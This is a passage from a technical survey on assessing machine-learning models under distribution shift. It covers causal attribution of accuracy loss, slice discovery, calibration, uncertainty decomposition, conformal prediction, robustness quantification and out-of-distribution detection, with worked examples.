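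These values differ from the accuracy a repair would gain. Undoing A alone would raise accuracy from 76% to 88%, a gain of 12 points rather than 9. Undoing B alone would gain 8 points rather than 5.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained the model on patients from the Midwestern United States, after removing some of the older ones, and applied it to patients from the South. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.037 worse in the South, and the method attributed 30% of this gap to age. Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data removed 37% of the gap. This worked better than retraining on the 250 available Southern patients, or on those patients together with the original data. The test compares several repairs, which few studies do, but the researchers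 had created the age difference themselves.

On the Camelyon17 microscope images, the same method attributed most of the lost accuracy to changes in the images rather than in their relation to the labels, as Liu and colleagues expected for image data. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) extends the approach to segmentation, which means outlining structures in a scan. It aims to separate the effect of a new scanner from that of new instructions for the people who draw the correct outlines.

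### Two causes that fit the same data

Zhang and colleagues assume that the analyst knows the causal graph and has measured every variable in it. Experts usually supply the graph, but algorithms can also infer one from patterns of dependence in the data. The graph for the intensive-care study drew on earlier work that used such algorithms. However, several graphs often fit the same data equally well, and the choice between them can completely change the explanation.

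In the earlier example of a clinical sign, label shift cut the share of patients who were sick from 50% to 10%, and the model's accuracy fell from 80% to 72%. Suppose the analyst now has the true diagnosis of every target patient.

If the graph has an arrow from disease to sign, the prevalence of the disease is the only mechanism that has changed. That change therefore accounts for all 8 points of lost accuracy, and the analyst would adjust the model for the new prevalence.

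If the arrow runs from sign to disease, two mechanisms have changed. Fewer patients have the sign (36% instead of 60%), and the chance of disease is lower both with the sign (25% instead of 75%) and without it (1.6% instead of 12.5%). The first change alone would raise accuracy to 83%, and the second alone would lower it to 54.4%. Their Shapley values are a gain of 10.3 points for the first and a loss of 18.3 points for the second. An analyst with this graph would conclude that the relation between the sign and the disease has changed, and might start collecting data for a new model.

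Both explanations reproduce the source and target data exactly, because any joint distribution of features and labels can be factored as P(features)P(label | features) or as P(label)P(features | label), as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) sets out. More labels would therefore not help an analyst choose between them. The explanation that needs only one change is simpler, but the better reason for choosing it is the medical knowledge that diseases cause signs.

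If an analyst leaves out the graph and treats each variable's distribution as a separate possible cause, a change in age will also appear as a change in blood pressure and everything else that depends on age. The method then attributes part of the drop in accuracy to each of these variables.

### Changed behaviour or broken data?

Recorded data can also change when the world hasn't. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos et al., 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening falls when subscribers listen less, in which case more of them will leave and the model may need retraining. It also falls when the software fails to match some subscribers to their listening records and fills in zeros. Those subscribers' behaviour hasn't changed, and engineers need to repair the data pipeline.

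Leest and colleagues simulated both cases and, without using target labels, estimated the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed leavers and false alarms. Importance weighting assumes that the population has changed. Its estimate was off by 0.01 when behaviour changed and by 0.16 when the matching failed. Optimal transport, which here assumes that only the recording has changed, pairs each new record with a source record and uses its label. Its estimate was off by 0.41 when behaviour changed and by 0.05 when the matching failed. Assuming that the F1 score had stayed the same gave errors of 0.12 and 0.09, so each method was less accurate than this when it assumed the wrong cause.

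The pipeline often holds the missing evidence, such as a log of whether each match succeeded. Engineers can then reproduce the fault in labelled source data by making the same share of matches fail. They also reweight the source data to resemble the current population, using only variables that the fault doesn't affect. Running the model on the result gives an estimate of its current performance. Running it again without the fault gives the repair gain:

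repair gain = performance with this fault repaired − current performance,

with the population and all other faults left as they are now. In the example with mechanisms A and B, this would give the engineer the 12 and 8 points that the Shapley values don't.

Leest and colleagues tested the method with simulated faults in fifteen real datasets. Their estimates of how much a repair would improve performance were more accurate when they reproduced the current population as well as the fault. This was true for every group of datasets, type of fault and performance measure they report. For missing values in the music data, the average error in the estimated F1 gain was 1.6 points when they reproduced both, 2.4 when they reproduced only the fault, and 3.3 when they assumed that repairs would gain nothing.

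Another test followed the music model through twelve weeks with five simulated faults. In week 6, a failed match affected many records, but repairing it would have gained little, while repairing a changed payment table would have gained the most. In week 12, replacing out-of-date listening records with fresh ones would have lowered the F1 score. The method missed a sharp fall in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled. The main experiments also assume that engineers have already identified each fault correctly, which may be the hardest part in practice.

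### Groups with high error

A two-point fall in average accuracy could come from a 20-point fall for one patient in ten. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHIFT, a pair of tests that looks for such groups without a causal graph. The analyst chooses the smallest group worth finding and the largest acceptable loss of accuracy. SHIFT first tests whether a change in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and outcome, has caused more than the acceptable loss in any group of at least that size. If so, it tests whether a change in one or a few variables could account for the losses across all groups.

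SHIFT keeps every explanation that the data do not rule out, so with a small sample it may keep several wrong ones. Singh and colleagues leave it to an expert to find the true cause among the explanations that remain. They report that corrections guided by SHIFT improved performance in experiments on real data.

Slice discovery searches a model's errors for groups of inputs, called slices, in which errors are common. *Domino* (2022) uses a model such as CLIP to represent images and phrases in the same space. It groups images that are close together and that the classifier gets wrong in similar ways, then looks for a nearby phrase to describe each group. It might find that a car detector often fails on "a photo taken at night". The method needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works on models whose internals an analyst can't inspect.

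Later methods search in other ways. LADDER, as *CASPER* (2026) describes it, compares the average representation of correctly classified images with that of misclassified ones and retrieves sentences that match the difference. *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses models that first score an image for named concepts, such as "striped", and then predict from those scores, so its slices are tied to concepts the model uses.

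To explain a fall in accuracy, the analyst has to compare each slice's size and error rate in the source and target data. A high error rate in the target data alone may not explain the fall. If the model always got 30% of night photographs wrong, those photographs can account for the fall only if they have become more common.

Searching through many groups also turns up some that look bad by chance. Suppose a model has a 10% error rate on every kind of case, and an analyst examines 1,000 groups of 20 cases. About 11 of the groups will have an error rate of 30% or more. *FreaAI* (2021) reports a group of 21 cases from a credit dataset with a p-value of 0.19, which means that a random group of the same size would do at least as badly about one time in five.

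*SubROC* (2025) guards against this by searching for slices in one part of the data and testing them in another. It compares each slice with 1,000 random groups of the same size and class balance, then corrects for the number of slices tested, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the reported slices. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) compares several such corrections and favours one that tests the most promising slices first, since these are more likely to be real.

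People can misread even a real slice. *Domino* left open whether engineers could act on its descriptions. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) showed people slices and asked them to identify where a model was failing. A description could fit most images in a slice, yet the model might do well on other images that fit the same description. For example, most misclassified cars might be photographed at night, although the real problem was rain. Different people also drew different conclusions from the same slice.

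An analyst can check such a hypothesis by collecting new images that fit the description and measuring the model's error on them. *GH-ESD* (2025) automates part of this for models that locate objects in images. A language model proposes possible failure patterns, a second model finds image regions that match them, and a statistical test checks whether errors are more common there. Repairs based on the groups of regions found this way improved object detection.

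## How far can confidence in a single decision be trusted?

Error rates describe many cases at once, but a doctor who receives a model's diagnosis of one patient has to decide whether to act on it. Most classifiers attach a probability to each answer. Because a single answer is either right or wrong, we can check a probability of 84% only against a group of cases, and the result depends on which group we choose.

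### Softmax and calibration

The last layer of a neural network classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, which can be any number. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Softmax turns logits of 4, 2 and 1 into probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%, so the network predicts the first class with 84% confidence. Softmax ensures that the probabilities are positive and add up to 1, but it doesn't ensure that 84% of the answers given with this confidence are right.

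Training often pushes confidence too high. It minimises the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. This loss keeps falling as p approaches 1, so a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still reduce the loss by becoming more confident. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports this effect in a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the network's test error fell from 29% to 27% while its loss on the same test images rose.

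A model is perfectly calibrated if

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p,

where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the label and P̂ the confidence. Of 100 answers with a confidence of 80%, about 80 should be right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The analyst sorts n labelled cases into bins B₁, …, B_M by confidence and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

ECE = Σ (|B_m|/n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|.

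Suppose a model gives 60 of 100 answers with 95% confidence and gets 51 of them (85%) right. It gives the other 40 with 65% confidence and gets 24 (60%) right. The ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points.

The expected calibration error (ECE) can be too low because errors cancel within a bin. If half the cases in a bin have a confidence of 61% and are right 80% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 69% and are right 50% of the time, the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 65%, so it adds nothing to the ECE. Chance can also make the ECE too high. With only 20 cases per bin and a confidence of 80%, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 7 percentage points. A model can also be calibrated over all patients but overconfident for old patients and underconfident for young ones.

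### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects a model's confidence after training by dividing every logit by a number T. The engineer sets aside some labelled cases, chooses the T that gives the lowest loss on them, and uses it for every later prediction. With T = 2, the logits 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence falls from 84% to 63%. The order of the classes stays the same, so the model's answers and accuracy don't change.

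Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling, which fits a single number, was enough to calibrate most networks they tried. It reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%. Matrix scaling, which fits thousands of numbers, overfitted the held-out cases and raised the ECE to 25.5%. On Reuters news articles, where the ECE was already 0.85%, temperature scaling did not improve it.

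These networks are old, and later designs may be overconfident to a different degree. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) applies temperature scaling before comparing newer model families, because differences in overall confidence can hide other differences in calibration.

### Ensembles and Bayesian approximations

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. For each input, it averages their probabilities. If three networks give flu a probability of 98%, 95% and 35%, the ensemble gives it 76%. An operator with only the first network would see 98% and not know that another network gave 35%.

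Bayesian methods reach a similar average from a different starting point. Many settings of the weights θ fit the training data D about equally well. Bayes' rule gives each setting a probability p(θ|D), which is higher if the setting fits the data well and was plausible beforehand. The prediction is then an average over all settings:

p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, θ) p(θ|D) dθ.

Nobody can compute this integral for a large network, so engineers draw a sample of settings and average their predictions. The methods differ in how they draw the sample:

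- Monte Carlo dropout switches off a random part of the network each time it processes the input, and repeats this many times.
- Variational inference replaces p(θ|D) with a simpler distribution, such as a separate bell curve for each weight, and adjusts the curves during training.
- Last-layer methods treat only the final layer's weights as uncertain, which is cheaper.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) reports the first large comparison of these methods under distribution shift. The tests used photographs with 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths, as well as digits, newsgroup messages and online advertisements. Every method's probabilities got worse as the shift grew. Temperature scaling worked well on unshifted data and under small shifts, but its ECE rose sharply under larger ones. On the advertisements, it gave worse probabilities under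 shift than the uncorrected network did. A value of T that suits unshifted data may be too small for shifted data.

Ensembles did best on most of the data. Doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't help under medium or large shifts, so the ensembles' advantage didn't come simply from having more weights. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of fifty. Variational inference did best on the digits but was hard to train on larger tasks, so results on small problems were a poor guide to larger ones. Most methods trained on digits were also highly confident when shown images of letters, although any digit they chose was wrong.

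Like the accuracy estimates based on disagreement, an ensemble gives no warning when all its members have learned the same mistake.

### Noise and ignorance

Researchers often divide uncertainty into two kinds. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) illustrates them with a coin that someone has flipped only a few times. Aleatoric uncertainty is the unpredictability of the next flip, which would remain even if the person knew the coin was fair. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing whether the coin is fair, and more flips would reduce it.

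The two kinds of uncertainty seem to call for different responses. If a patient's symptoms fit two diseases equally well, the doctor needs another test, but if the training data included too few similar patients, engineers need to collect more.

The usual way to separate them uses an ensemble and entropy, H(p) = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k, which is zero for a certain prediction and highest when all classes are equally likely. With M models that give distributions p₁, …, p_M and average p̄,

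total = H(p̄),

aleatoric = (1/M) Σ H(pᵢ),

epistemic = total − aleatoric.

The epistemic part of the uncertainty is large when each model's prediction has high confidence but the predictions disagree. The table shows the result, in bits, for two models and two classes.

| Probability of disease from each model | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
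| 100% and 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The average probability is 50% in every row, so the ensemble's confidence alone can't distinguish them.

Recent work gives several reasons to doubt that these formulas separate noise from ignorance. One is that the two parts add up to a total that can't exceed 1 bit when there are two classes. If the models' average entropy is 0.9 bits, the epistemic part is at most 0.1 bits, even if the models have seen almost no similar cases. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) shows this effect in artificial data, where the formula underestimates epistemic uncertainty in the noisy region. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) analyses which values are possible for a given number of models and classes. It connects these limits to "epistemic uncertainty collapse", where the estimate of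 epistemic uncertainty falls even though the gaps in the training data remain.

In practice, aleatoric and epistemic estimates also tend to rise and fall together. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found them so strongly correlated on ImageNet photographs that they hardly captured different things. Some correlation is inevitable there, because images that people find ambiguous are often hard for models too. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes evidence that the two do about equally well at detecting unfamiliar inputs, the intended use of epistemic estimates, and at predicting disagreement among human labellers, the intended use of aleatoric ones.

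The line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is also not fixed. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict the result better than chance, so what counts as noise depends on the model of the coin. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring an additional feature can reduce supposedly irreducible uncertainty. For example, a blood test might distinguish two patients whose recorded symptoms are identical.

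More data doesn't always reduce ignorance. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty that isn't noise remains after any amount of deployment data but disappears after a single observation of another kind. In the moving object example from control theory, velocity readings can't determine the object's position, but a single position reading can. An operator who takes "epistemic" to mean that more of the same data will help would waste effort collecting it.

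*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for more than two concepts. For a decision about one case, the total uncertainty may be enough, because it can rank cases by risk even if the split into aleatoric and epistemic parts is wrong. Choosing between another test and more training data does depend on the split, and the formulas used to calculate it provide only weak evidence for that choice.

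### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. The guarantee doesn't require the model's probabilities to be calibrated. The most common version works as follows for a 95% guarantee:

1. Take labelled cases that the model did not train on, such as 99 patients.
2. Score each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct class. A high score means that the model did badly.
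3. Set the threshold at the 95th smallest of the 99 scores. In general, for n cases and a permitted miss rate α, use the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new patient, include every class whose score would be at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.90, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 10%. The earlier prediction of 84%, 11% and 4% would then give a set of two classes.

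The proof relies on exchangeability, meaning the 99 old patients and the new one are equally likely to have come in any order. The new patient's score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, if there are no ties. The set contains the right class whenever the rank is 95 or lower, which happens with probability 95%. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, though its sets are large.

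The 95% is an average over possible new patients and possible samples of 99 labelled patients. The true coverage (the share of new patients whose set contains the right class) varies around 95% from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. With samples of 999 labelled patients, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points.

The average over patients matters more, because it can hide low coverage in some groups. Suppose coverage is 97% for nine-tenths of patients and 77% for the rest. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 77% = 95%, as promised, but the sets miss the right answer nearly eight times as often for the smaller group. The 95% figure is therefore misleading for patients in that group. The operator can correct this by setting a separate threshold for each group, but only for groups that appear in the records and have enough labelled cases.

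A 95% guarantee for every individual is impossible without more assumptions. Lei and Wasserman proved in 2014 that, for numerical outcomes and continuously varying inputs, any method with such a guarantee would need infinitely wide intervals on average. This is because no two patients are exactly alike, so the data never contain a group of identical cases to average over.

Even the size of the set can be misleading. Suppose 70% of sets contain one class and 93% of these are right, while 99.7% of the larger sets contain the right class. Overall coverage is again 95%, but a doctor who acts only when the set has one class would be wrong in 7% of those cases.

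Distribution shift breaks the coverage guarantee because new cases are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. If the smaller group in the example grows from 10% to 50% of patients and nothing else changes, coverage falls to 87%. Tibshirani, Foygel Barber and colleagues showed in 2019 that importance weighting of the old scores restores the guarantee under covariate shift if the weights are correct.

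Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, works under any kind of shift if labels keep arriving. After each case t, it changes the miss rate αₜ that it uses to set the threshold:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where α is the target, errₜ is 1 if the last set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ controls the speed. With α = 5% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.95 points, which makes the next sets larger. A success raises it by 0.05 points, so 19 successes cancel one miss. In the taxi recession, the sets would grow as the tips came in.

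This recovers the long-run average. With these settings, the average miss rate over T cases is within 96/T of the target, which is almost 10 percentage points after 1,000 cases and about 1 point after 10,000. A method could meet the target by including every class 95% of the time and none the other 5%, which would not help with any decision. Labels that take months to arrive also leave the threshold out of date for months.

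### Withholding the least certain answers

In selective prediction, the model answers some cases and passes the rest to a person. The simplest rule is to withhold answers whose confidence is below a threshold. An analyst with labelled cases can withhold answers one at a time, starting with the least confident, and plot the error among those that remain.

The ten validation cases from the earlier comparison of accuracy estimates show how withholding low-confidence answers affects the error rate. The model's confidence ranged from 0.51 to 0.99, and its answers at 0.51 and 0.72 were wrong. If it answers every case, its error rate is 20%. Withholding the least confident answer reduces the error rate on the rest to 11%. Withholding the next two, which were right, raises it to 14%, and withholding the fourth reduces it to zero. The operator must decide whether eliminating these errors justifies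 sending four cases in ten to a person.

Using confidence to decide which answers to withhold depends on how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones, which is different from calibration. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 80% and is right 80% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help in choosing which answers to withhold. Withholding half of them at random would leave the error rate at about 20%. Another model, also right 80% of the time, might give its right answers a confidence of 52% and its wrong ones 51%. It is very poorly calibrated, but withholding the fifth of its answers with the lowest confidence would remove every error.

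Ovadia and colleagues point out that a model can achieve a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) by giving every case the overall class frequencies. They therefore also use the Brier score, which rewards probabilities that are calibrated and that differ between cases. Temperature scaling divides all logits by the same number, T, to improve calibration. With two classes, this doesn't change how cases rank by confidence. With more classes, the order can change somewhat.

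Whether an operator needs good ranking or good calibration depends on the decision. A hospital whose experts can review 50 scans a day needs good ranking, so that it can send them the 50 most doubtful. Calibration matters when the operator has to weigh the harm of a wrong answer against the burden of referring the case to an expert. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a referral, the model should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 10%. A threshold of 90% confidence achieves this only if the model is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence.

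### How much change can a decision withstand?

Robustness quantification measures how far a model could be perturbed before a particular prediction changed, and treats predictions that withstand larger changes as more reliable. It does not require estimating how far the target data have shifted. It differs from adversarial robustness, which concerns small changes to the input.

Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, apply the idea to generative classifiers, which learn the joint probability p(c, x) of each class c and input x. Their global measure replaces a share ε of that distribution with any other distribution. The robustness is the smallest ε that can change the prediction. The worst replacement puts all its probability on the input together with the runner-up class, which leads to

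ε = Δ / (1 + Δ), with Δ = p(first class, x) − p(second class, x).

In the earlier example of a clinical sign, 45% of source patients are sick and have the sign, and 15% are healthy and have it. For patients with the sign, the prediction "sick" therefore has Δ = 0.30 and a robustness of 23%. Another 35% of source patients are healthy without the sign, and 5% are sick without it, so the prediction "healthy" for patients without the sign also has a robustness of 23%, although the model's confidence is 75% for "sick" and 87.5% for "healthy". Because Δ uses joint probabilities, it is small for any rare input, so the global measure also reflects how unfamiliar an input is.

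The local measure perturbs each component of the model separately, here the share of patients who are sick and the frequency of the sign in each class. This gives a robustness of 22% for patients with the sign and 24.5% for those without it. These figures don't show that either prediction is safe, because a component can change by more than this. When the share of sick patients fell from 50% to 10%, the change was equivalent to ε = 80%, far beyond both limits, and most of the "sick" predictions became wrong.

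In tests on artificial data, Detavernier and De Bock trained a naive Bayes classifier, which treats features as independent within each class, on as few as 25 cases. The uncertainty measures became worse at ranking errors as the training set shrank or the shift between training and test data grew, while the two robustness measures declined much less.

In *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) repeated the comparison on 14 real datasets and added generative forests, which are related to random forests. They withheld the least reliable predictions first and averaged the accuracy of the remaining ones over all withholding rates. The table shows this average accuracy for total uncertainty and local robustness, as a mean over the 14 datasets calculated from their published results. The last column counts the datasets on which local robustness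 was the best of eight measures. In the third setting, the training set had 50 cases, and each feature value had a 20% chance of being wrong.

| Model and setting | Total uncertainty | Local robustness | Datasets where robustness was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, ordinary data | 89.6% | 88.7% | 6 of 14 |
| Generative forest, ordinary data | 87.9% | 89.6% | 7 of 14 |
| Naive Bayes, little and corrupted data | 83.4% | 84.2% | 9 of 14 |

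For naive Bayes on ordinary data, robustness performed best on more datasets than any other measure, but its average was lower than that of total uncertainty because it did badly on a few. It beat total uncertainty when the data were scarce and corrupted, as its supporters would expect, but only by 0.8 points.

Detavernier and De Bock also combined the two approaches by taking a weighted average of each case's position in the two rankings. They report that the combination was usually best, but this includes ties in which one ranking received all the weight. Combining uncertainty with local robustness beat both individual rankings on 4 of the 14 datasets for naive Bayes and on 2 for the forests. Combining uncertainty with global robustness beat both on 8 datasets for naive Bayes.

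Later results suggest that the type of model matters more than the choice between uncertainty and robustness measures. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) compared nine measures on 11 datasets. The forests' most confident predictions were less reliable than their predictions in general. Accuracy was 81.4% on the most confident 10% and 85.3% on the most confident 75%. Choosing the 10% by any of three robustness measures raised accuracy to between 90.2% and 90.5%, and choosing them by ensemble-based epistemic uncertainty raised it to 91.7%. For naive Bayes, ordinary confidence worked about as well as the alternatives.

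The paper does not name a best measure, because the measures' ranking changes with the model and the share of decisions withheld. Robustness is more practical than the ensemble measures, which required training ten classifiers instead of one.

These experiments used small tables of data with discrete features, so they may not apply to large neural networks. Lassance and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, propose a measure that works for any classifier with class probabilities:

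r = (p₁ − p₂) / p₁,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities. A top probability of 40% with a runner-up at 5% gives r = 0.875, while 60% against 40% gives only 0.33. They prove that if the true distribution is closer to the model's than r, by their measure of distance, both give the same prediction. But the operator doesn't know that distance, and even the best possible prediction can be wrong about a particular patient.

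Lassance and De Bock warn that an overconfident model will also have high values of r, and recommend calibrating the model first. With only two classes, p₂ is 1 − p₁, so r and ordinary confidence rank cases in the same order, and using either one would withhold the same cases.

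## Does an unfamiliar input mean a wrong answer?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection scores each input by how much it differs from the training data, and the operator withholds the model's answer when the score passes a threshold. It is meant to catch inputs like the letters that Ovadia and colleagues showed to networks trained on digits. This helps only if the inputs with high scores are also the ones the model gets wrong.

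### Four common scores

Two of the scores use a classifier's logits, z₁, …, z_K. Maximum softmax probability is the ordinary confidence, max p_k, and a low value suggests an unfamiliar input. The energy score is

E(x) = −log Σ exp(z_k),

and here a high value suggests an unfamiliar input. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 give a maximum softmax probability of 84% and an energy of −4.2. If every logit rises by 10, the probability is still 84%, but the energy falls to −14.2. The energy score therefore keeps information about the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards.

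The other two scores use h(x), the internal features that the network computes just before the logits. For the Mahalanobis distance, the analyst calculates the average features μ_c of each class in the training data and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

d(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

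Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An input 2 units from the nearest class average along the first feature has a score of 2²/2² = 1. If it is 2 units away along the second feature instead, the score is 2²/0.5² = 16, because training examples are rarely that far from their class average in that direction.

Nearest-neighbour distance compares the input with individual training examples. The features are first rescaled to length 1, giving u(x) = h(x)/‖h(x)‖, and the score is

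d_k(x) = ‖u(x) − u₍k₎‖,

where u₍k₎ is the k-th closest training example. This doesn't assume that each class forms a single cluster, but the operator has to store the training features and search them for every input.

### What counts as unfamiliar?

An input can be unfamiliar because it belongs to a new class, such as a frog shown to a model trained only on cats and dogs. It can also show a familiar class in a changed style, such as a cat in fog. Or it can be improbable, like a very long taxi ride at four in the morning, which may be as rare in deployment as in the source data.

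Inputs from new classes are the clearest case of out-of-distribution data, but for changes in style there is no natural point at which an input becomes out of distribution. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with CIFAR-10 photographs. A network classified 94% of the original images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 80%, then 55%, then 38% as the brightness was increased in steps. Treating the first step as out of distribution would mean rejecting many images that the network still classifies correctly.

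An input can also be improbable without coming from a shifted distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which each input is a single number. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and new ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values −3 and 3 are equally improbable among familiar inputs. But 3 is about 55 times more likely among the new inputs than among the familiar ones, while −3 is about 3,000 times more likely among the familiar ones.

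A detector that flagged values improbable under the exact familiar distribution would treat −3 and 3 alike. Its AUROC for separating new inputs from familiar ones would be 0.86, compared with 0.92 for a detector that flagged only high values. But the analyst has to know where the new inputs lie to choose the better detector.

### The OpenOOD benchmark

Researchers often compare OOD scores on OpenOOD, a collection of methods and image datasets first published in 2022. A detector has to distinguish test images of the classes the model was trained on from images in other datasets. For a model trained on CIFAR-100, *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) lists Tiny ImageNet, which has similar pictures of new classes, as a near-OOD dataset. The far-OOD datasets include handwritten digits, house numbers and textures. Researchers usually report results as AUROC or as FPR95, the share of OOD images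 that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar images.

OpenOOD has also expanded beyond this format. *OpenHAIV* (2025) describes OpenOOD's "full-spectrum" tests, which also include familiar classes in changed styles, and OpenOOD-VLM, an extension for models that combine vision and language.

The benchmark was still in regular use in 2026. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) uses it to compare a new method with more than 20 earlier ones on CIFAR and ImageNet. Some figures come from the OpenOOD leaderboard or the original papers, so differences in tuning may affect the ranking.

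*Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) combines OpenOOD with OpenMIBOOD (medical images) and ICONIC-444 (industrial images). It tunes the methods separately for each benchmark, because most were developed on everyday photographs. It also adds an "extreme" category, in which a CIFAR-100 model receives medical or industrial images.

In the standard near and far tests, every OOD image belongs to a new class, so the model's answer is always wrong. But the detector is supposed to accept every familiar image, including those the model misclassifies. It loses points for flagging these errors, even though an operator would want them flagged.

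### How many errors would a perfect detector catch?

Suppose a model receives 1,000 inputs, of which 100 are novel because their style has changed.

| Inputs | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Novel | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| All | 915 | 85 | 1,000 |

A perfect novelty detector rejects only the 100 novel inputs. It catches 40 of the 85 errors (47%) but also rejects 60 correct answers. The error rate among the accepted answers falls from 8.5% to 5%. The detector's AUROC is 1 for detecting novelty but only 0.70 for detecting errors. Rejecting the 100 answers with the lowest confidence scores instead would catch more errors if at least 41 of those answers were wrong.

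If the 100 novel inputs belonged to new classes, the model would get all of them wrong. The detector would then catch 100 of 145 errors (69%) without rejecting any right answers. But this share depends on how common new classes are. If they made up only 1% of inputs and the model still got 5% of familiar inputs wrong, the perfect detector would catch about 17% of the errors.

Guérin and colleagues ran this test on real images. They paired each of three familiar datasets with nine kinds of OOD data: three with new classes, three with changed brightness, blur or pixelation, and three with adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a model fail. They used the known origin of each image to simulate a perfect OOD detector, and measured how well it detected the errors of two networks.

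Even with new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most tests, because it accepted familiar images that the networks misclassified. It missed more under the other two kinds of shift, where it also rejected many right answers. These percentages would change with the mix of images, as in the example above.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors and found that their ranking depended on whether the task was to detect OOD inputs or errors. For example, Outside-the-Box, which flags features outside the ranges seen in training, clearly caught the largest share of errors but had no clear lead in detecting OOD inputs.

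Guérin and colleagues recommend judging monitors by the model errors they catch rather than the unfamiliar inputs they flag. They call catching such errors out-of-model-scope detection. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adopts this distinction for camera-based systems that help aircraft land.

The change of goal also affects how engineers should build a monitor. Most detectors treat all the training data as safe, including the examples that the model gets wrong. When Guérin and colleagues removed the misclassified examples before fitting Outside-the-Box, the average share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, and the share of its rejections that were correct changed little. The gain is small, but the step takes almost no extra work because the labels are already available.

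### OOD scores against plain confidence

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared OOD scores with methods designed to estimate confidence or detect errors. Their benchmark, FD-Shifts, includes images from the same source as the training data, corrupted images, unfamiliar varieties of known classes, and new classes. For each method, they withheld a growing share of the answers, starting with the lowest-scoring, and averaged the error rate of the remaining answers over all the shares withheld. A lower average is better, but even a perfect ranking can't bring it to zero if the model makes errors.

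The table shows this average for a vision transformer, a type of image network, with maximum softmax probability and Mahalanobis distance. In the new-class tests, Jaeger and colleagues left out familiar images that the model misclassified, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Test images | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs, same source as training | 8.6% | 18.8% |
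| Wildlife photographs, shifted | 7.1% | 17.0% |
| Lymph-node images, shifted | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| Wildlife photographs, with new classes | 26.7% | 36.0% |
| CIFAR-100, with new classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
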